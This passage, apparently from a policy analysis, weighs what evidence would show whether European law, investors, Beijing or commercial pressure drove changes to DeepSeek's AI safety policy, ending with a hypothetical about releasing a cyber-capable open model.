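Internal records would be the most useful evidence of what caused the changes. If DeepSeek began drafting its policy before September, framework 3.0 didn't prompt it. If a draft mentions the AI Office, or DeepSeek has sent European officials a risk report, European law is a much more likely cause. A funding agreement that requires outside tests would likewise make investors a much more likely cause.

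A notice from a regulator to several developers would be strong evidence that Beijing caused the changes, particularly if the developers later published similar clauses. DeepSeek removed its policy within a day, which may also be a clue. If the policy returns without its passages on loss of control, official discomfort becomes a more likely explanation. If the only change is looser conditions for releasing weights, commercial pressure is the better explanation.

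The companies' conduct will reveal most about their motives when those motives conflict. Suppose DeepSeek plans to release an open model that is excellent at cyberattacks, customers want it, and export officials have cleared it. If DeepSeek still keeps the weights private, the most likely reason would be its own concern about the danger. If it publishes the weights and stops only when an official objects, Beijing's instructions matter more than the company's own policy.
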